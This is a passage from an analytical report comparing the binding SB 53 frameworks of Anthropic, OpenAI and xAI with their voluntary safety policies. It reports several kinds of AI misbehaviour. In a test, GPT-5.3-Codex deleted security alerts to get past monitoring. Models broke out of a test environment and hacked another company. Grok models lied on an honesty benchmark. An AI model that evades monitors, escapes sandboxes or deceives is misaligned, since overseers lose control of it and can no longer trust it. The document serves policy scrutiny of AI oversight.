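- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, one that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
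- People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for instance by interfering with the training of their successors.
- Models automate or dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI.

None of the four entries in the voluntary policy covers cyberattacks, which the compliance framework covers along with nuclear and radiological threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. If an AI model carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would count as a catastrophe under California law, but the voluntary policy has no threshold for it. However, Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework lists no separate category for automated research, the subject of the voluntary policy's longest entry.

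### What the company must do at a threshold

The voluntary policies tend to be more specific about what a company does when a model crosses a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework assigns no particular safeguards to any tier and has only a general rule that OpenAI holds back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It allows models within those levels to proceed to further development and internal use, but it does not explicitly commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that exceeds them.

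The promise about development goes back to OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's report for the Paris summit, that version allowed development to continue only if a model scored "high" or below after safeguards. OpenAI left such a promise out of its 2026 compliance framework, which probably reduced California's power to enforce it. If the Preparedness Framework was the binding document from January to May, California could have sought a fine during those months had OpenAI broken the promise. After 28 May it no longer could, at least under the rule that a developer must follow its own framework. OpenAI announced its first Critical model, Astra, about three months later.

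Nothing public indicates that OpenAI changed documents with Astra in mind. A simpler explanation is that EU enforcement was approaching and the company needed a public document that followed the Code of Practice. Still, the change removed the halt's legal backing shortly before OpenAI had a model to which the halt could apply.

Anthropic's voluntary policy lists the company's own plans beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For the second weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and send policymakers proposals for early detection. Those protections include software that screens for dangerous requests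 and answers, and rewards for people who find ways around it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

At the threshold for automated research, the company promises much more. It promises to finish ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search those logs for threats, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also promises to publish Risk Reports and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. These plans are concrete, but none of the entries for the four thresholds requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model.

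Anthropic's compliance framework, like OpenAI's, sorts abilities into tiers. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that Anthropic's framework attaches no binding safeguards to these tiers. Anthropic describes the document as explaining its "approach to mitigations", which is compatible with that reading.

| Document | Status | Main risks | What follows at a threshold |
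|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Binding under SB 53 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | No fixed safeguards, according to Gallagher |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Specific plans for each threshold, but no general duty to pause |
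| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Binding under SB 53; public summary for the EU Code | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Voluntary; probably binding from January to May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards |

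Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, concluded that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth". The frameworks had become more detailed as legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Who may change the documents

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and the rule does not prevent it from weakening the framework repeatedly. A company could therefore drop a safeguard on the day it releases a model and publish the new framework four weeks later, as long as it made no misleading statement in the meantime.

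Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described this to Nolan as a very low floor: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This fits a wider pattern. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws with rules abroad, the think tank CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

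Safety leaders at OpenAI may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the legal function oversees the process and chooses what to consider in the framework's yearly assessment. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI does not say that either body must approve them.

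Putting lawyers in charge makes sense for a document that exists to satisfy the law. They know what California and the EU require and can see when a promise no longer matches what the company does. But the company can fix that mismatch by either changing its conduct or rewording the promise. Safety staff may argue for changing the conduct, but they don't control the process.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a more formal procedure for changes than SB 53 requires. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic can set this procedure aside without breaking SB 53, but as long as it follows it, the public learns of changes sooner than the law requires.

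OpenAI's change of documents in May shows that the legal rule may be loose in practice. If the Preparedness Framework had been the binding document, replacing it was arguably a material change that required a justification. In its announcement, OpenAI explained the new framework's purpose but did not name the document it replaced or list the promises that would no longer be binding. It is unclear whether California would accept such an announcement as a justification, and the answer would affect how useful the amendment rule is to anyone outside the company.

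### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was the policy's best-known promise. The second version, in October 2024, made the requirements more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

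Anthropic dropped the general commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. The company described a collective action problem. It argued that society's risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused, the least careful could set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules had created pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

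The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by Anthropic would do little for public safety if customers and researchers moved to a company with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that this had not yet happened. It gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem, two weeks after reporting that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research.

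Version 3.0 replaced the old pledge with narrower ones that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, the company will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic decides it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

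Under these clauses, missing safeguards are no longer enough to require a pause, as they were under the old policy. Anthropic must also know enough about its competitors, and it warns that it often will not. Version 3.1 makes explicit that the company may still choose to pause in other circumstances. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse course on version 3.0, although it also described the company's framework as comparatively detailed.

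The new policy also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap for Anthropic's own work. The company calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments. Outsiders now have more information about Anthropic's reasoning than they had before, but the company has promised to stop under fewer conditions.

SB 53 did not apply to the decision to drop the pledge, because Anthropic had already declared the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. When it published the compliance framework in December, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic announced the February change openly, publishing the new text and a long explanation on the first day, but it did so under its own rules. Even if the policy had been binding, the law would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published the new text and a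 justification within 30 days.

### Is the binding document the thinner one?

Gallagher argues that Anthropic has reversed what the law intended by putting detailed commitments in a policy that nobody can enforce and vague ones in its compliance framework, which California can enforce. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. That would resemble the symbolic compliance found in other industries.

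The documents support part of this charge. At both companies the binding document covers risks that the voluntary one leaves out, so it is not thinner in every respect. OpenAI's binding document also describes how the company responds to incidents and protects its models from theft, and it commits the company to consider every six months whether its EU safety reports need updating. The charge is much stronger when it concerns what a company commits to do once a model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI carried its biological thresholds over to the binding document almost unchanged but left out the halt to development that went with the highest one. Anthropic's two documents have differed less in this respect since February, mainly because the company removed the strictest promise from its voluntary policy.

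A thin framework can also limit what the public learns. SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries at release of the assessments made under their binding frameworks. If a company puts an assessment only in its voluntary policy, it may be able to leave the results out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law also provides no systematic way to check whether a company keeps even its binding promises. The group expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

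The companies argue that a legal minimum leaves them free to do more elsewhere and to change their approach as the science develops. OpenAI says that it uses the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, and that the framework may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July 2026, which shows how often a company may want to revise such a policy. One amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, because some of the information had become too sensitive.

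But speed is a weak reason for keeping a separate document. SB 53 would not have delayed any of those amendments, since it lets a company change its framework first and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

Legal liability is a better reason to keep the documents separate. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had not met the exact terms in several instances. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but each could have counted as a violation if the policy had been its SB 53 framework. A prosecutor might well have ignored a three-day delay, but a cautious lawyer would have advised the company not to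 promise a date. A voluntary policy lets safety staff set demanding targets and admit when they miss them.

That reasoning works well for test schedules and research goals, which a careful company may miss for harmless reasons, but less well for a promise to stop. A company fully controls whether it keeps training a model, so it is unlikely to break such a promise by accident. SB 53 also lets it withdraw the promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Making the halt binding would therefore be a small burden on OpenAI unless it expected to continue anyway. The public would gain a legal right to an explanation if the company changed its mind.

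SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to the voluntary documents. If a Risk Report described a safeguard that Anthropic knew did not exist, the Attorney General could probably act. But the ban does not require a company to carry out a plan that it later abandons openly.

Gallagher proposes that standards be written outside the companies, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator. The article also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst, that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Both would leave the technical rules to specialists, but they differ on whether those specialists may work for the companies that must follow the rules.

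Both companies have since asked for stronger law. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to test for defined risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act. In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, whose first version it had fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic's request is consistent with its reason for dropping the pause, because a rule that bound every competitor would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. But neither request explains why a company could not put its own conditions for stopping into its binding framework now.

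SB 53 and the EU rules led both companies to publish new documents and to address cyberattacks and manipulation, risks that one of their voluntary policies had left out. There is no public evidence that either company's compliance framework has caused it to delay, change or cancel a model. The clearest decision about stopping in this period was Anthropic's choice to remove its pledge to pause, and the legal requirements did not affect that decision.

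## Who interprets the rule: the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but someone has to decide how a framework applies to a particular model. OpenAI made that decision itself when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, responded with the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53.

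OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI release to receive that rating. The company uses three tests as warnings: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on flaws in real web applications, and Cyber Range, in which a model plans and carries out a whole attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the warning score on all three. It completed 80 percent of the Cyber Range scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. The High level is for models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the rating because it could not rule it out.

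The rating affected how OpenAI released the model. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company delayed the access developers would need to automate use of the model at scale, and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. Those controls protect against malicious users, but the Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model.

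### Two readings of one row in a table

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table, with the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. For a High model, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment (heavy use by the company's own staff) and does not mention autonomy.

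The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could use the model to launch more attacks, and the model itself could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The second danger arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for internal use of any model with a High cybersecurity rating. The company had meant to require them "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading it did not have to apply the safeguards.

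The best argument for OpenAI's reading rests on the rule's purpose. If a model can escape control only when it can act alone for a long time, a model without that ability does not need the safeguards. Also, under the framework, staff should first identify plausible ways for harm to occur in a given deployment and then choose safeguards against them. A separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still researching lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High.

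The text of the framework fits the Midas Project's reading better. The safeguards column lists what OpenAI must do, and the drafters left out of it a condition that they had written into the column beside it. The table on research is consistent with either reading. High ratings in biology and self-improvement don't by themselves require misalignment safeguards, so the entry on autonomy would still serve a purpose even if a High cybersecurity rating were enough to require them.

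An appendix to the framework also addresses low autonomy. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy tests. This makes low autonomy something the company has to demonstrate to meet the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement never applied. OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative, which weakens the point a little.

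Outside readers mostly favour the stricter interpretation. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the language was not ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, also took a High cybersecurity rating to trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". Its writer had no release to defend or attack, so the hedge suggests that the wording left at least a little doubt.

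There was much less doubt about the other facts. OpenAI staff were using the model heavily, and *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes the team using early versions to improve the training of later ones. The company had been monitoring internal use for about five months, but its system reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. The admission was candid, because the framework includes after-the-fact review among its examples of oversight and OpenAI could have argued that its system was adequate. It also left OpenAI's defence dependent on its reading of the table and its judgment of the model's autonomy.

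The disputed requirement covered internal use, so delaying the public release would not have ended any violation if OpenAI's staff had kept using the model. The company would have had to restrict its own researchers' use of the model or build better safeguards for it.

### The evidence on autonomy

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the system card, the company named one of these evaluations, TerminalBench, in which a model performs tasks by typing commands into a computer. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, ten months after it had committed in the framework to work towards rigorous ones.

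GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the proxy, a version of TerminalBench. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its score as 77.3 percent, up from 64 percent for the previous Codex model and ahead of Anthropic's best model at the time. For the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI had fixed warning levels in advance, and under these it had to treat the model as High. It did not say what TerminalBench score would have worried it, so no score could have forced a conclusion about autonomy. The tasks also cover only part of what the framework means by long-range autonomy, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

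The system card contains other evidence, and it is mixed. Some of it supports OpenAI:

- Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.
- In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped before solving a challenge, it had often given up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions.
- The model failed three of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, two of which were among the hardest.

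Other results suggest considerable autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, saw it make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of work. OpenAI concluded from the Cyber Range results that the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy".

In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many security alerts that the simulation stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this vulnerability, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The model had defeated a monitoring system in a simulation, and the framework lists models that can do this to OpenAI's own monitoring as a risk. However, the model was following instructions to attack the network, so this is not evidence that it was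 trying to escape anyone's control.

None of these results shows that the model met the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, but they make it hard to rule out, and Mowshowitz argues that this should have been enough. OpenAI assumed the model had the cybersecurity ability because it could not show otherwise, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the ability was present. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the table.

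OpenAI could answer that its framework treats cybersecurity as a tracked category with formal thresholds and long-range autonomy as a research category without any, so there was no autonomy threshold to rule out. That is a fair description of the framework, but OpenAI's reading also makes a binding safeguard depend on an ability the company could not measure, so in effect its uncertainty about that ability favoured fewer safeguards.

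Outside testing did not fill the gap. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* assessed a Codex model from November 2025 and found that further development would pose low risk from the threats it studied, if trends held over the next six months. GPT-5.3-Codex came out within that period, so the finding gives OpenAI's view some support. But METR could not rule out a sudden jump in ability, and its assessment relied partly on OpenAI's assertions.

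### What the Safety Advisory Group's agreement can establish

The Safety Advisory Group had better information than any outside critic because it could see the full test results and the records of how employees were using the model. Its review of the question is evidence that OpenAI followed its own procedure and did not just overlook autonomy. If the group examined the evidence seriously, that would also help the company show good faith.

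The group's agreement is much weaker evidence that the conclusion was right. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. The group also oversees the company's compliance with the framework, so if it had found that the safeguards were required, heavy internal use would have gone ahead without them under its own supervision. The members may have judged honestly and correctly, but outsiders cannot tell this from their agreement.

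The spokesperson cited the group on the model's autonomy but did not say whether the group had also approved the reading of the table. The framework gives the group the final word when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but no similar authority to interpret the rest of the text. Even if it did, a court, rather than a company body, would decide what SB 53 requires.

An investigator could ask for records, since OpenAI promises in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary. The records might show whether anyone raised the misalignment safeguards before staff began using the model heavily, and whether the group considered what would change its mind about autonomy. The public has only a spokesperson's one-sentence account of the group's view.

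### The argument for compliance, premise by premise

OpenAI did not set out its legal case as a formal argument, but its statements imply one along these lines:

1. SB 53 binds OpenAI to its published safety framework, which in February 2026 was the Preparedness Framework.
2. The framework is ambiguous about whether a High cybersecurity rating is enough to require misalignment safeguards.
3. Where the framework is ambiguous, OpenAI's intended meaning settles the matter, even if the company explains it only at release.
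4. OpenAI intended the safeguards to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy.
5. GPT-5.3-Codex does not have long-range autonomy.
6. OpenAI therefore did not owe the safeguards and did not break the law.

Both sides appear to accept that the law bound OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project's accusation depends on this. The critics mainly dispute the claim that the framework is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". If Calvin is right, the framework requires the safeguards for any High model in large-scale internal use, regardless of OpenAI's intentions or the evidence on autonomy.

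The Midas Project's fallback argument is that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording ahead of the release. This argument matters most for other companies. If a developer can find an ambiguity in a promise once the promise becomes inconvenient, and then choose the less demanding reading, its framework restricts it only as much as it wants.

In OpenAI's defence, somebody has to interpret a framework before each release, and SB 53 doesn't assign that task to anyone else. Companies interpret statutes too, and a court can later rule that they were wrong, but they don't write those statutes themselves. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear. A judge might treat a safety framework the same way, although the contract rule protects the other party to a bargain, and a framework has no other party.

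Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what it intended in April 2025. Early drafts or internal messages could confirm or undermine its account. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection. If the burden of proof lies with OpenAI, neither critic has to show that the model was highly autonomous.

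### Whether a regulator could have settled it in advance

A regulator could probably have settled the table's meaning easily. OpenAI had published the wording ten months before the release, and a High cybersecurity rating was foreseeable. An official who approved frameworks before companies used them, as Canadian officials do with fish processors' plans, might have asked which safeguards such a rating would trigger and required a clear answer in the text. California does not require this approval, and Gallagher notes that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model's release.

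A regulator would have found the model's autonomy harder to judge, because it would have faced the same lack of tests. It could still have set the burden of proof, for example by requiring a developer to assume autonomy until it had a test that could show otherwise. Government experts also had access to this model before release. The American centre tested its hacking ability, and the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards against malicious users and found a way around them in about ten hours. Neither was responsible for checking whether OpenAI was keeping the promises in its framework.

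However, advance review might not have led to stronger safeguards. If an official had insisted on the strict reading, OpenAI could have used its right to amend the framework, added the words about autonomy and continued as before. Calvin complained partly that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. An update would have been easy for OpenAI, and it would have given the public an open amendment with reasons instead of a note deep in a system card about what the old text had meant.

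### What followed

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The following months brought no public sign of enforcement over this release, and California did not sue OpenAI until November 2026. Mowshowitz remarked that avoiding a few million dollars in possible fines would not justify delaying the model by even a day. He also thought the law created an awkward incentive, because it exposed OpenAI to punishment for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it.

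OpenAI did not withdraw the model. On 9 February, the day before Nolan's article appeared, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the model was coming to three popular programming tools made by other companies. OpenAI later changed the cybersecurity safeguards, for example by blocking individual dangerous messages instead of moving suspicious users to a weaker model. These changes again dealt with malicious users.

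OpenAI had promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but no new version appears to have come out before August, when the company was rewriting the document for other reasons. Meanwhile, it applied its reading to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a model also rated High in cybersecurity, again reports no evidence of long-range autonomy. It cites TerminalBench and adds that GPT-5.3-Codex showed limited coherence and persistence in internal use. Internal use is more relevant evidence than a benchmark score, but OpenAI published no figures for it. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of Irregular's 11 multi-stage attack scenarios, up from none for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the card for an April release, reaches the same conclusion from the same kinds of evidence.

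The wording mattered less legally from 28 May, because the compliance framework OpenAI adopted that day does not assign specific safeguards to any tier.

No public evidence shows that SB 53 changed a decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the law may have influenced OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI published its note about the ambiguous wording before the Midas Project's accusation became news, and a company that can be fined for departing from its framework has a reason to compare the text with its conduct. The comparison led OpenAI to explain the rule rather than apply the safeguards.

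The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston asking where the safeguards were, now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that, in the company's tests, the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The incident shows that a model could escape its controls in roughly the way that the framework's risk column had described in 2025. It does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, because both models were newer. OpenAI immediately paused some research runs and began raising security standards in its research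 environments, at what it called great cost and with delays to its research.

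## Who chooses the tests and thresholds: xAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because a table was ambiguous and the company had no threshold for long-range autonomy. A numerical limit on a public test should be harder to dispute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, adopted such a limit in August 2025 and six days later published results for a model that exceeded it.

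### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 set two numerical conditions for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for honesty. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive people could make an AI system harder to control.

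*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* introduces MASK, which tests whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request for disinformation, and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter in a separate conversation to establish what the model believes, and compare the two answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so sincere mistakes and evasive answers are not counted as lies.

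xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, which is designed for writing software, lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. xAI wrote that this was not a serious concern at the time, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. The company suggested that the lying was partly due to safety training, which had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

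The framework had no exception for coding models. It did have a clause under which the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified, but xAI neither invoked this clause nor mentioned the limit in the model card. The card also undercuts the reason xAI gave. xAI wrote there that it had run most of its usual tests on the model because customers can use it for general chat.

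Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, so a false report about its actions could do more damage than a false answer in a chat. The MASK results reveal little about that danger either, because xAI ran the test as a plain conversation, without the software that lets the model act. If MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, xAI needed a better one, but it reported no other measure of deception.

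The coding explanation could not apply to Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model that followed in September. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47 percent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63 percent when it did not. Customers could use either mode. An added instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent, so the model would still have failed when it did not reason first. xAI left the instruction out of the deployed product, although it said in its framework that it directly instructed its models not to deceive users. The company recommended that developers add the instruction themselves where truthfulness mattered most.

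In November, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 Thinking lied on 49 percent of questions and that the version that answers directly lied on 46 percent. (Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49 percent an honesty rate.) Both versions met the limit, but both lied more often than the older Grok 4, at 43 percent. The limit allowed newer models to be less honest as long as the rate stayed below half.

A score of 49 percent is also too close to the limit to be distinguished from it. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50 percent by about three points in either direction, and xAI published no margin of error. The score does not show that xAI adjusted the model until it passed. The company did train Grok 4.1 to be more honest, but a limit should encourage that. The score also does not mean that Grok lied in half of its ordinary conversations, because MASK covers only situations that push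 a model towards lying.

xAI did not explain why it chose one in two. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to the test itself, arguing that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems largely right. A model that misstates a fact when a prompt pushes it to is behaving very differently from one that hides its plans from its developer. In the framework, xAI acknowledged that realistic tests for loss of control are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

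xAI's framework also did not say whether its one-in-20 limit on weapons questions applied to plain requests or to requests from people trying to defeat the safeguards, who are the people the safeguards are meant to stop. When xAI tested a filter for Grok 4.1 that blocks requests for restricted knowledge, the filter missed 3 percent of plain biology requests, but 20 percent of those that came with an attack designed to get past it. The model itself might have refused some of the requests that got through.

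### The limit under SB 53

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework to comply with the law. The company replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which had a threshold of more than 100 deaths, with California's, which has a lower threshold. It kept the MASK limit, so for the first time the state could seek a fine if xAI deployed a model that exceeded that limit. It also kept the clause about benefits outweighing risks, which would have given the company a defence.

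The next April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the model lied on 27 percent of the questions in "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modifications. Customers could use the model as a single agent or as several agents working together, but the score covers only the single agent. xAI explained that the test overrides a model's instructions in a way that interferes with a group of agents. The explanation is reasonable, but xAI still released the multi-agent mode without the measurement its binding framework relied on.

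xAI (2026) then dropped both numerical limits from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, the latest version. The new text follows the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice and is stricter in one respect, because xAI commits to develop and release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That finding, however, reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to tiers and thresholds without putting a number on any of them, and does not explain why the old limits went.

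xAI kept the benchmark but changed the grading. Its version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67 percent of the questions under this grading, a figure that xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a corrected figure of 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6. The company made the correction within a week of publishing the card.

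| Model | Test | Share of questions on which it lied | Status of the 50 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | MASK | 71.9% | Voluntary |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Voluntary |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Voluntary |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Modified MASK | 27% as a single agent; no score for several agents | Binding under SB 53 |
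| Grok 4.5 (2026) | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | Withdrawn |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Withdrawn |

The regrading has a sensible basis, since an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But speakers also have roles in many situations where honesty matters. If a prompt tells a model to act as a company's spokesperson and deny a fault, the denial could be graded as a performance or a lie, and xAI made that decision for its own models. Because xAI published no scores for Grok 4.5 under the old grading or for Grok 4.20 under the new one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to under 1 percent came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

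xAI released the models that exceeded the limit before California could enforce it, and withdrew the limit after six months under the law. No public evidence suggests that the limit delayed or changed a release during those months.

### Whether Google had to test Deep Think again

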